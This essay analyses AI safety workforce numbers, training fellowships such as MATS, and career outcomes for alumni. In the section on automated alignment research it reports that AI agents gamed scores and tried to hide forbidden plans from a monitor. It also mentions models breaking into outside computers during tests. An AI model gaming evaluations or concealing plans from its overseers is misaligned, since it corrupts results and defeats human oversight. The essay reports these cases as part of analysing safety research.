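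McAleese put the Apollo programme at one extreme and the law of universal gravitation, which took one person, Isaac Newton, at the other. Apollo could use hundreds of thousands of people because it had a clear goal and a vast amount of hardware to build and test. AI safety has much less to manufacture, and its researchers disagree about what a solution would look like.

Comparing safety staff with capabilities staff assumes that a company needs more of the first as it hires more of the second. That makes sense for testing, because testing more models takes more people, but less sense for research, because a training method that removes a fault can work for every company that adopts it. The ratio also depends heavily on which other employees are counted. With 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, OpenAI has one for every 21 or 22 others, but many of those others work in sales or administration.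 No one has shown what ratio would be safe, and a company could improve its ratio just by cutting capabilities staff.

McAleese thinks the vaccine, fusion, genome and physics projects are closer to AI safety because they were technical, recent and focused on a specific challenge. He concludes that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem. He got the figures from ChatGPT with web search, and his comment gives no other source, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

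His examples also leave out how long people worked. If 2,000 vaccine researchers worked for one year and 3,000 genome researchers worked for 13, the genome project had 1.5 times as many people but took almost 20 times as much labour (39,000 person-years against 2,000). On these assumptions, the AI safety field at its 2025 size would need 35 years to match the genome project's labour.

The word "focused" also matters. On McAleese's figures, the genome project had about 150 researchers at each of some 20 centres, all working towards one agreed goal. The 67 active technical safety organisations he counts have nine people each on average and pursue many different research programmes. By the broad 80,000 Hours count, AI safety may already have a few thousand people, but they don't work as a single project. Three of the four projects on the list had also achieved what they set out to do or made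 major discoveries, and the list includes no comparable efforts that failed.

Someone replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. That is right if the possible harm is a global catastrophe, because a few thousand unnecessary salaries would cost little by comparison. But this argument supports hiring more people only if they would reduce the risk, and it sets no upper limit, so by itself it would justify 100,000 people as easily as 10,000.

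### From 1,100 to 10,000

Ten thousand is an arbitrary target, roughly nine times the 2025 count, but it shows how long growth takes. At a constant rate g, the number of years is:

ln(10,000 ÷ 1,100) ÷ ln(1 + g)

McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff, and his two counts imply growth of 40 per cent a year for the whole field. The table starts from his September 2025 count and includes a target of 3,000 people, about the size of the genome project.

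| Target | At 21% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people | 5.3 years (end of 2030) | 3.0 years (autumn 2028) |
| 10,000 people | 11.6 years (spring 2037) | 6.6 years (spring 2032) |

To grow by a constant percentage, the field would have to add more people each year. In the last year before it reached 10,000, it would have to add about 1,700 people at the lower rate or 2,900 at the higher rate, which is more than twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. All of the new people would need supervisors. If the field instead kept adding 230 people a year, the high end of its recent growth, it would not reach 10,000 until the 2060s.

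Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than these growth rates do. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, treats superintelligence as imminent. If that is right, even the 3,000 would probably arrive too late. In 2025 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Either growth rate would produce the 10,000 by then. But the question defines parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is a weak guide to when AI could do most jobs. In July 2026 Narayanan thought that reorganising work around AI had barely begun and would take a couple of decades. Training newcomers is worthwhile on a timeline that long, but anyone who expects dangerous systems before 2030 should favour moving experienced people into safety work.

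### If change is slow

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades, because a model's new abilities have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to adapt.

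Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones until they had redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs, which took nearly 40 years. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that somebody already suspected sepsis.

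On this view, most harm arises when people deploy AI, so hospitals, regulators and employers have many chances to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI does not "even seem particularly hard". They expect people in ordinary jobs to spend a growing share of their time controlling AI systems, much as crane operators control machines that do the lifting.

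If they are right, the field might need far more than 10,000 hospital engineers, bank auditors and medical device inspectors who know how AI fails, rather than 10,000 alignment researchers. Few of these people would hold dedicated AI safety roles, so a count of the field would miss most of them. Green jobs would then be a better comparison than the genome project.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the argument about slow adoption to deliberate misuse. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They propose resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that safety doesn't depend on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. They want governments to build it through ordinary policymaking and complain that the US government is bad at this. Resilience also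 requires staff, though more of them would work in public health and computer security than in AI laboratories.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but thinks AI's risks to computer security and biology are too unusual for ordinary regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent. The claim that harm arises mainly at deployment is also weaker now that Anthropic's models have broken into outside computers during tests, not while customers were using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of the remedy was standard engineering, but Anthropic also needed alignment research to learn how flawed training affects a model's behaviour.

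The economic half of their case is stronger than the safety half, and they accept that a reader can agree with one and reject the other. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan limited the framework to a world without a "future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. He doubts that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence, because obstacles such as clinical trials lie outside the computer. But the argument from scale holds even if there is only a small chance that he is wrong, so the slow-change view is a better reason to hire more regulators and engineers than to stop hiring alignment researchers.

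### If AI systems do the research

The labour could also come from AI itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents invented and tested ways to make other models behave better. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the results fit the new, narrower title better.

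Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five "automated alignment researchers", all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

- It read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
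- It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
- It submitted its code to a monitor, another AI system that checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
- It trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes:

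(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

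The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit, an AI system held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, working for up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, less than a researcher's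 pay for one hour.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit one idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The winning score was also the highest of about 150, and because the scores are slightly random, picking the highest pushes the result up. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its general abilities, but a researcher might have fixed this after one failed run. The researchers may also not have been the field's strongest.

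In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But it had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

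All ten faults already had tests, so the agents could always measure their progress. They could not do this for a fault that was new or had no test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment on them could take days too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

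Bowkis and colleagues had warned in May that such research could go wrong even if no agent meant to sabotage it. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If this raised the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.5, any number of their studies would be worth fewer than two independent ones. A wrong result about safety is also harder to correct by trial and error than most scientific mistakes, because testing it may mean releasing a dangerous system.

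How many people automation could replace depends on how much of the work it covers. If agents do a share p of a researcher's work at almost no cost in time, and the rest takes as long as before, her output rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work before AI. If the same were true of safety research, fully automating that third would make each person 1.5 times as productive, so 1,100 people would do the work of 1,650. For those 1,100 to match the output of 10,000, agents would have to do 89 per cent of the work. The Anthropic experiment suggests that agents could soon do most of the work on faults that have good tests, but it provides no such figure for research as a whole.

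Cheaper research could even increase the demand for staff. Narayanan notes that radiologists' employment has grown even though AI can read scans, partly because faster and cheaper work attracts more of it. In AI safety, if many more methods were proposed, people would have to design new tests, look for errors and decide whether a model is safe to release. Those jobs require experienced researchers, whom managers already struggle to find, whereas the agents' work in the experiment resembles what a junior researcher often does.

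## Competition for training places: the MATS intake of summer 2026

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, or 5.7 per cent. These figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 analyses of MATS admissions on a website that names no author or publisher. The overview page, *MATS fellow selection*, dates from May 2026 and recommends changes for the autumn intake. It draws on five rounds of application records and on mentors' ratings of fellows, which only MATS would normally hold, so someone working at or for MATS almost certainly wrote it.

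The official pages support part of this. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Neither page gives the number of applicants, so the figure of 2,203 comes only from the unsigned analysis.

### From application to offer

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
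|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Attracted a mentor's interest, usually a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A language model then rejected the 212 who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

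The second stage removed far more people, 1,187 in all. Language models scored each application against written criteria. For the empirical track, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50 per cent of the mark for technical execution, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. MATS welcomes people from all backgrounds and doesn't require experience in AI safety, but its formula favoured applicants with relevant experience. The mark for research skills was multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the research they wanted to do, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring field and by 0.60 if it came from a distant one. Someone with a 3 for everything would therefore score 3.0 with directly relevant experience but 2.4, a fifth less, with distant experience.

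The 804 who remained applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Some applied to one or two streams and others to more than 20. Mentors read the applications, tested or interviewed the people who interested them, and ranked their favourites. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 people ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Some of the overview's rounded figures differ from those in the stage-by-stage table. The overview puts the number of people who reached the mentors at about 600, but *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives that number for the empirical track alone, for which the table has 638. Some people also reached the mentors without a high enough score, through one of three side routes described in *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* Another summary line gives the share of people reaching the mentors who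 were ranked by them as about 30 per cent, but 189 out of 804 is 23.5 per cent. The table is more reliable because its rows add up.

Of the 126 offers, 107 went to applicants who had chosen the empirical track. The success rate was 6.4 per cent among all those who chose that track, compared with 5.2 per cent for theory and 3.8 per cent for policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these rates don't show which kind of work the successful ones went on to do.

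The waiting list suggests that MATS had more suitable applicants than places. It could probably have taken all 189, 50% more than it did, without admitting anyone whom every mentor had passed over. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. At those rates, the extra 63 fellows would have cost $2.7 million, plus housing, food and travel, and would have taken up more of the mentors' time.

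### How well the process selects

The second-stage score predicted moderately well which applicants mentors would rank. According to the selection analysis, when one ranked and one unranked applicant are picked at random from those who reached mentors, the ranked applicant has the higher score 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Mentors almost never ranked anyone in the lowest-scoring tenths of this group.

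Predicting who will do well as a fellow is harder. In three earlier rounds, information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. (The overview's summary, "at most ~25%", contradicts its own figures.) Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission in all three rounds but barely correlated with those ratings. The comparison covers only people who got in, most of whom presumably coded well, so it can't show that the test would be useless for the whole pool. It does suggest that a slightly higher score meant little near the cut-off, and that MATS probably turned away some people there who would have done as well as some it accepted.

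Rejected applicants often try again, so adding up applications over several rounds counts many people more than once. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them, against 6.2 per cent of first-timers. The returning applicants may have improved, or perhaps only the stronger ones came back.

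### From 33 per cent to 4.3 per cent

MATS reports that it accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes everyone who submitted the first form; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7 per cent.

The gap is wide because many people submitted a first form but did not complete an application. In 2025, MATS considered an application only if it included at least one form for a specific stream. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for what must be the summer 2025 round. An offer rate of 7 per cent means about 102 offers, and if those were 4.3 per cent of all first forms, about 2,400 people had submitted one.

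This makes it hard to say whether competition grew in 2026. The same page gives 2,210 completed applications for that summer, or 2,203 without duplicates, and describes this as substantial growth. But in 2026 applicants filled in the stream forms only after two rounds of screening, so the 2,203 are more comparable to the 2,400 people who began an application in 2025 than to the 1,454 who finished one. On that basis, the number of applicants fell slightly and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3 to 5.7 per cent. Comparing 5.7 per cent with the 2025 rate among people who finished an application, 7 per cent, would suggest that getting in had become harder. Among the 804 people who reached the mentors in 2026, the acceptance rate was 15.7 per cent.

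The acceptance rate has fallen since 2022 whichever denominator is used, since even 7 per cent is about a fifth of 33 per cent. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become better. Mentors' average ratings of them stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four rounds before summer 2026, though mentors may have come to expect more.

MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting everyone who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of applicants for winter 2026. This is good evidence that a well-known programme can find enough people willing to mentor, but weaker evidence that enough of them are suitable. According to *MATS mentor selection*, advisers rate the candidates, who may be rejected because they are inexperienced or because the advisers think their research is less useful. MATS might also turn away good mentors because it can't pay for more fellows.

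The 27 per cent is also consistent with what hiring managers told MATS Research, that they had nobody to supervise beginners. A MATS mentor may spend as little as an hour a week with a fellow for 12 weeks, with help from a research manager on MATS's staff. Supervising a new employee takes years, and many people who would happily mentor a fellow don't have time for that.

### Other programmes

| Programme | Format | Acceptance rate | Origin of the figure |
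|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | part-time, online, unpaid | about 18% | an applicant's report, autumn 2025 |
| MATS | full-time, paid, 10 to 12 weeks | 5.7% | selection analysis, summer 2026 |
| Pivotal | full-time, paid, 9 weeks | about 3% | the programme's own typical rate |
| ERA | in person, paid | about 1% | an applicant's recollection |

Pivotal (2026), which runs a fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent of applicants. At a 3 per cent acceptance rate, 25 places would mean more than 800 applicants. The figures for SPAR and ERA come from an applicant who blogs as yeedrag and are partly hearsay. SPAR took about 300 people in a recent round, and can accept more than other programmes because it doesn't have to pay or house them.

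These rates overstate how hard it is to get a place somewhere, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, which have 100 places each. Each programme accepts 5 per cent of its applicants, but 500 people, or 25 per cent, find a place if nobody takes two. SPAR's published figures show a similar effect within one programme. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects and 33 per cent of those who applied to between six and ten. Part of that difference may arise because stronger or keener people apply to more projects.

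### The cost of applying

The applicant known as yeedrag spent 22 hours on MATS and did not get in:

- General application: 4 hours
- Forms for specific streams: 13 hours
- Coding test: 2 hours
- Work test, a research proposal for a mentor: 3 hours

The applicant also submitted six other applications, spending about 60 hours in total, and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra (a fellowship at the Berkeley research centre Constellation). Astra accepted the coding score from MATS, and the applicant could reuse polished answers to general questions in several forms. The applicant scored 600 out of 600 on the coding test and knew of people who got into MATS with 480 or 500.

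Those 22 hours belong to a round before the summer 2026 reforms. MATS (2026) shortened the general form, which most people could now finish in one to two hours, and the new order of stages spared most applicants the stream forms. As a rough estimate of what the whole round cost applicants, suppose that everyone spent 1.5 hours on the general form, that the 804 who reached the mentors each spent 13 hours on stream forms, and that the 519 who attracted interest spent another five hours on tests:

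(2,203 × 1.5) + (804 × 13) + (519 × 5) = about 16,400 hours

That is about nine years of full-time work, or 130 hours for each offer. If all 2,203 applicants had filled in stream forms, the total would have doubled. The 13-hour figure is from one applicant who filled in the forms carefully, so the true total may well be lower.

Pivotal has shortened its application too. Most people need less than an hour for the main form and 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Shortlisted candidates then have a video interview, a work task and a personal interview. Pivotal encourages people to compare the cost of applying with the expected benefit. Someone who values her time at £20 an hour and spends four hours on an application uses £80 worth of time. With a 2 per cent chance of success, she breaks even if the place is worth £4,000 more to her than her alternative (80 ÷ 0.02). A place that could start a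 new career is easily worth that to many people.

An applicant's own chance of getting in is hard to estimate. The average rate is a poor guide because mentors rarely choose people with low scores, so everyone else has better odds than the average. The calculation also leaves out how discouraging repeated rejection is and how much time applying takes from other applications. An unemployed applicant who can manage only ten applications this month might do better to send some of them to less competitive places.

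### More fellows than new posts

One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships that year. It has no breakdown and may leave out several hundred more people in policy and governance programmes. MATS's 120 summer fellows are about a twentieth of the total, and many of the others must be in part-time programmes such as SPAR.

If the 1,100 full-time workers counted in 2025 increase by 21 to 30 per cent in a year, the field would add 230 to 330 posts. This estimate is generous, because the field probably gained 140 to 230 a year from 2022 to 2025. On these figures, six to eleven people finish a fellowship for every net new post.

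This estimate overstates the competition for several reasons. It counts people twice if they finish two fellowships in the same year. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses the careers of more than 600 alumni, includes over 200 people who did MATS. Thirteen people in the data had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and another programme, AI Safety Camp. Many fellows are also students who will return to their degrees. Employers also hire to replace people who leave the field, and the count of 1,100 posts probably misses some, since the plausible range for late 2025 runs up to 2,000.

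The table applies all four corrections. The shares of repeat fellows, students and leavers are assumptions, because nobody has published good figures for them.

| | Mild competition | Middle case | Severe competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships finished in 2026 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| After removing repeat fellows (30%, 20%, 10%) | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,250 |
| After removing returning students (30%, 20%, 10%) | 980 | 1,440 | 2,025 |
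| Posts in the field | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Net new posts (30%, 25%, 21%) | 600 | 375 | 231 |
| Replacements for leavers (10%, 7.5%, 5%) | 200 | 113 | 55 |
| Total openings | 800 | 488 | 286 |
| Fellows per opening | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Only people who leave AI safety altogether count as leavers, not those who move between safety employers.

The mild case combines the most favourable assumption in every row and still has more fellows than openings. The middle case, with three fellows per opening, is more believable, but it is still based on the assumption that every opening is suitable for a fellow. Many openings go to experienced engineers, people with doctorates, lawyers or operations staff who never did a fellowship. If half do, the middle case rises to six fellows per opening, close to the low end of the uncorrected range.

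Students who finished a fellowship in 2024 and their degree in 2026 are also looking for work now, which partly offsets the deduction for this year's students. People who found nothing in 2025 may still be applying. About 75 per cent of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so most of the summer 2026 group won't need a job until 2027. The extensions postpone the competition and give fellows longer to prove themselves, but they don't create permanent posts.

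The odds of finding a position also vary widely between programmes. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, so its graduates seem to have much better odds than the average of one in three or one in six. If so, people leaving shorter, part-time or less well-known programmes must on average have worse odds.

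## What happened to the people who were trained

MATS advertises that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety. Its surveys have covered at most half of them, and the survey with the clearest figures is consistent with a true share anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. Other evidence suggests 60 to 80 per cent, but that range includes people who do research without an employer.

### The 80 per cent claim

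In autumn 2025 MATS made the claim only for alumni "who graduated before 2025". It kept that limit in one notice for the summer 2026 round, but in another it gave the figure for all alumni. The limit matters because 98 of the 446 fellows up to then had taken part in the most recent programme, and 75 of those 98 were staying on for a funded extension. Those 75 were doing safety research but hadn't yet had to find a job. MATS now puts the figure at 75 per cent for everyone who finished before 2026.

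MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were researching independently. The two groups add up to 78 per cent, close to the advertised figure.

If 72 people are 46 per cent, MATS had about 157 alumni. Of these, 35 had a job or internship in the field, 21 were independent researchers, 16 were doing something else and 85 did not answer. The possible shares are:

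- If none of the 85 work in the field: (35 + 21) ÷ 157 = 36 per cent
- The same, counting only jobs and internships: 35 ÷ 157 = 22 per cent
- If all of the 85 work in the field: (35 + 21 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90 per cent

Both extremes are unlikely. But for the 80 per cent figure to have been correct in 2024, 70 of the 85 alumni who did not reply (82 per cent) would have had to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among those who did.

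The opposite seems more likely, because people with good news have more reason to reply. An alumnus at a safety organisation probably still talks to MATS staff and benefits if the programme is well regarded. Someone now working at a bank may never see the email, and someone who has had a year of job rejections may not want to describe it. However, some busy people ignore surveys, and job-seekers have a reason to keep in touch with a programme that passes on vacancies.

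The size of the effect depends on how much more likely successful alumni are to reply. Among the replies, the odds of being in the field are 56 to 16, or 3.5. If alumni in the field are k times as likely to reply as other alumni, the true odds are 3.5 ÷ k. If k = 2, the true odds are 1.75, and the share in the field is 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or 64 per cent. The last column repeats the calculation for people with a job or internship.

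| How much likelier successful alumni are to reply | Working in the field | With a job or internship in it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 78% | 49% |
| 1.5 times | 70% | 39% |
| Twice | 64% | 32% |
| 3 times | 54% | 24% |

MATS's autumn 2025 notice also provides a separate check. It gives a headcount of more than 200 pre-2025 alumni working on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, including the latest 98, so at most 350 or so could have graduated before 2025, and at least 57 per cent of them were working in the field. The headcount comes from MATS's own advert, but it doesn't depend on who answered a survey. It is also a year newer than the survey, and some alumni will have found jobs in that time.

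A reasonable estimate for alumni from before 2025 is therefore 60 to 80 per cent. The advertised figure may be correct, but it is at the top of that range.

### Three more sets of records

About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS contacted the 36 fellows who had taken part, and 18 replied. Of these, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent did some safety-related work. The fellows were already a select group, because the extension required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, generally, a grant from an outside funder. Of the 50 applicants, 14 had been unsuccessful.

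The MATS selection analysis, the unsigned website with the admissions figures, includes a survey of 123 alumni, conducted in the third quarter of 2025. Its summary and table give different figures for how many respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. In the summary, the share is between 50 and "80%+", depending on the cohort. In the table, which covers 106 respondents, the share is at least 83 per cent in every cohort, and the rows add up to 101 people, or 95 per cent.

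The next column of the table lists 86 of the same 106 people as working at a frontier AI company, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. It lists everyone in the newest cohort at a frontier company, although most of them should still have been on MATS's own extension. Blank answers can't explain the high figures, because the analysis treats a blank as a "no". Neither column is safe to use, because the table probably records something other than the current employer, perhaps the organisation where a fellow's mentor worked.

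The summary also gives professional contacts and a stronger CV as the main ways MATS had helped, ahead of skills. In the table, however, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by the CV with 30, contacts with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21, though the last three together outnumber skills. The difference matters for judging how much the training adds to the field, because better skills increase what the field can do, whereas a better reference may mainly help one applicant beat another to the same post.

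For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programmes and found that around 80 per cent of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work, and calls it "directional". Some of the profiles belonged to people who were still on a fellowship.

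Clay estimates that his profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 alumni the programme claims. A commenter suggested that people who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profile, while some senior researchers remove it to avoid messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first was more likely. If so, the 80 per cent figure is too high.

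| Evidence | People found | Share of alumni | In AI safety, of those found | If nobody else is | If everybody else is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS spring 2024 extension | 18 | 50% | 61% full-time | 31% | 81% |
| MATS survey, late 2025 | 106 | 24% | 95%, doubtful | 23% | 99% |
| LinkedIn, nine programmes | 647 | 33–50% | about 80% | 27–40% | 90–93% |

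Three of the four figures are high, but this is weak confirmation because all of them tend to miss people who have left the field. Those people are less likely to answer a MATS survey or mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

A company that runs its own fellowship can hire the people it trains. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of those from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Its job advert gives a figure of over 40 per cent, which is compatible with this because the advert counts offers, and some people decline them.

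If 150 of the 200 have finished, Anthropic has hired more than 50 safety staff this way. That is large compared with the 119 that Glass.ai found there in March 2026, which makes Anthropic's complaint about that count a little more believable.

The early hiring rates are based on few people. Anthropic planned only 10 to 15 fellows for its first cohort, and they would not officially be its employees. In a group of 12, one extra hire raises the rate by about eight percentage points.

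The 35 per cent is not comparable with the 80 per cent from MATS because it counts only fellows who joined Anthropic. Anthropic gives no figure for those who went elsewhere, saying only that it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organisations. Anthropic also looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role at the company, so its fellows are unusually likely to accept one.

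Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the MATS extension of spring 2024. Most of those fellows hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person joined such a company, in a technical job outside safety. An employer that runs a fellowship can watch somebody work for months, and hiring managers told MATS Research that they valued this kind of evidence most.

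OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027, so it has no hiring record yet (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and can use an office in Berkeley. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't practise the implementation work that companies tend to give to their own engineers. The announcement describes a programme for external researchers and doesn't mention jobs afterwards.

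### What people do without a post

The best breakdown is for the 18 people from the spring 2024 extension. Converting the percentages in the MATS follow-up into people gives this:

| Main activity in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| Doctorate | 4 |
| Job at an established organisation | 3 |
| Out of work | 3 |
| Industry job outside AI safety | 1 |
| Running a safety organisation they had co-founded | 1 |

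MATS's summary puts 6 per cent, or one person, at technical safety organisations, while the main text puts about 17 per cent at "established orgs". The total comes to 18 people with the second figure. Either way, at least twice as many people were working independently as had joined a safety organisation.

In Clay's data, 11.1 per cent of fellows later did another fellowship. The share was 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. Clay thinks this is inefficient, because all nine programmes are meant to lead directly to a job. One commenter compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating. Another wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would prefer a grant. A second fellowship can bring a better mentor or a finished paper, but it takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer.

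Independent research usually depends on grants. MATS found that funding was a bigger obstacle for its fellows after the winter 2023–24 programme than at the start, while most other obstacles had shrunk. Over 60 per cent reported that their publication record was holding them back. The extension helps with that, as about three-quarters of the spring 2024 group published a paper, a blog post or some code.

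The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two main funders of that extension, has since closed because its managers wanted to step back, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Its successor still gives money to individuals, typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The MATS stipend for summer 2026 was $15,000 for 12 weeks. At that rate, $10,000 lasts eight weeks and $150,000 lasts a little over two years, if none of it is spent on computing.

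No one has counted the people who carry on without pay. *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentions one who built evaluation tools at night and on weekends. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes its writer's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer calls funding the main requirement "because it enables everything else", has no complaints about how people behaved, and urges others to stay. This is one person's experience, and it predates the first open MATS round.

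Four of the 18 were doing a doctorate, and for two people this had been the first choice. MATS concluded that moving into academia was easier than getting into a frontier company. A doctorate provides several years of income and supervision, but a few fellows were wary of committing to three or four years.

**Capabilities work.** By a rough estimate, about 30 of the 647 people in Clay's sample (4.5 per cent) work at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may work on policy or products rather than on making models more capable. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) accepted as "real and important" the criticisms that training programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, and that some of those people ended up advancing capabilities.

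There are hardly any figures on how many trainees took ordinary industry jobs or left the field altogether. One of the 18 was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. In the 2024 survey, 16 of the 72 respondents were neither employed in alignment or control nor researching it independently. Those 16 may have included students and people in policy jobs. The 85 who never replied are the most likely to have left.

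### Money, visas and morale

The three fellows who were out of work had been unemployed for about five months. In that time, an engineer earning $222,000 a year, the Bay Area median for 2020, would have made $92,500. Most fellows would earn less, particularly outside the United States, but they have often already lived on a stipend for half a year. A new graduate with no savings may have to take the first job they are offered.

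Older entrants can lose more. At least three of the experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through an eight-stage hiring process over eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviewers found most of these people through outreach that followed an earlier article they wrote, so the group may not be typical.

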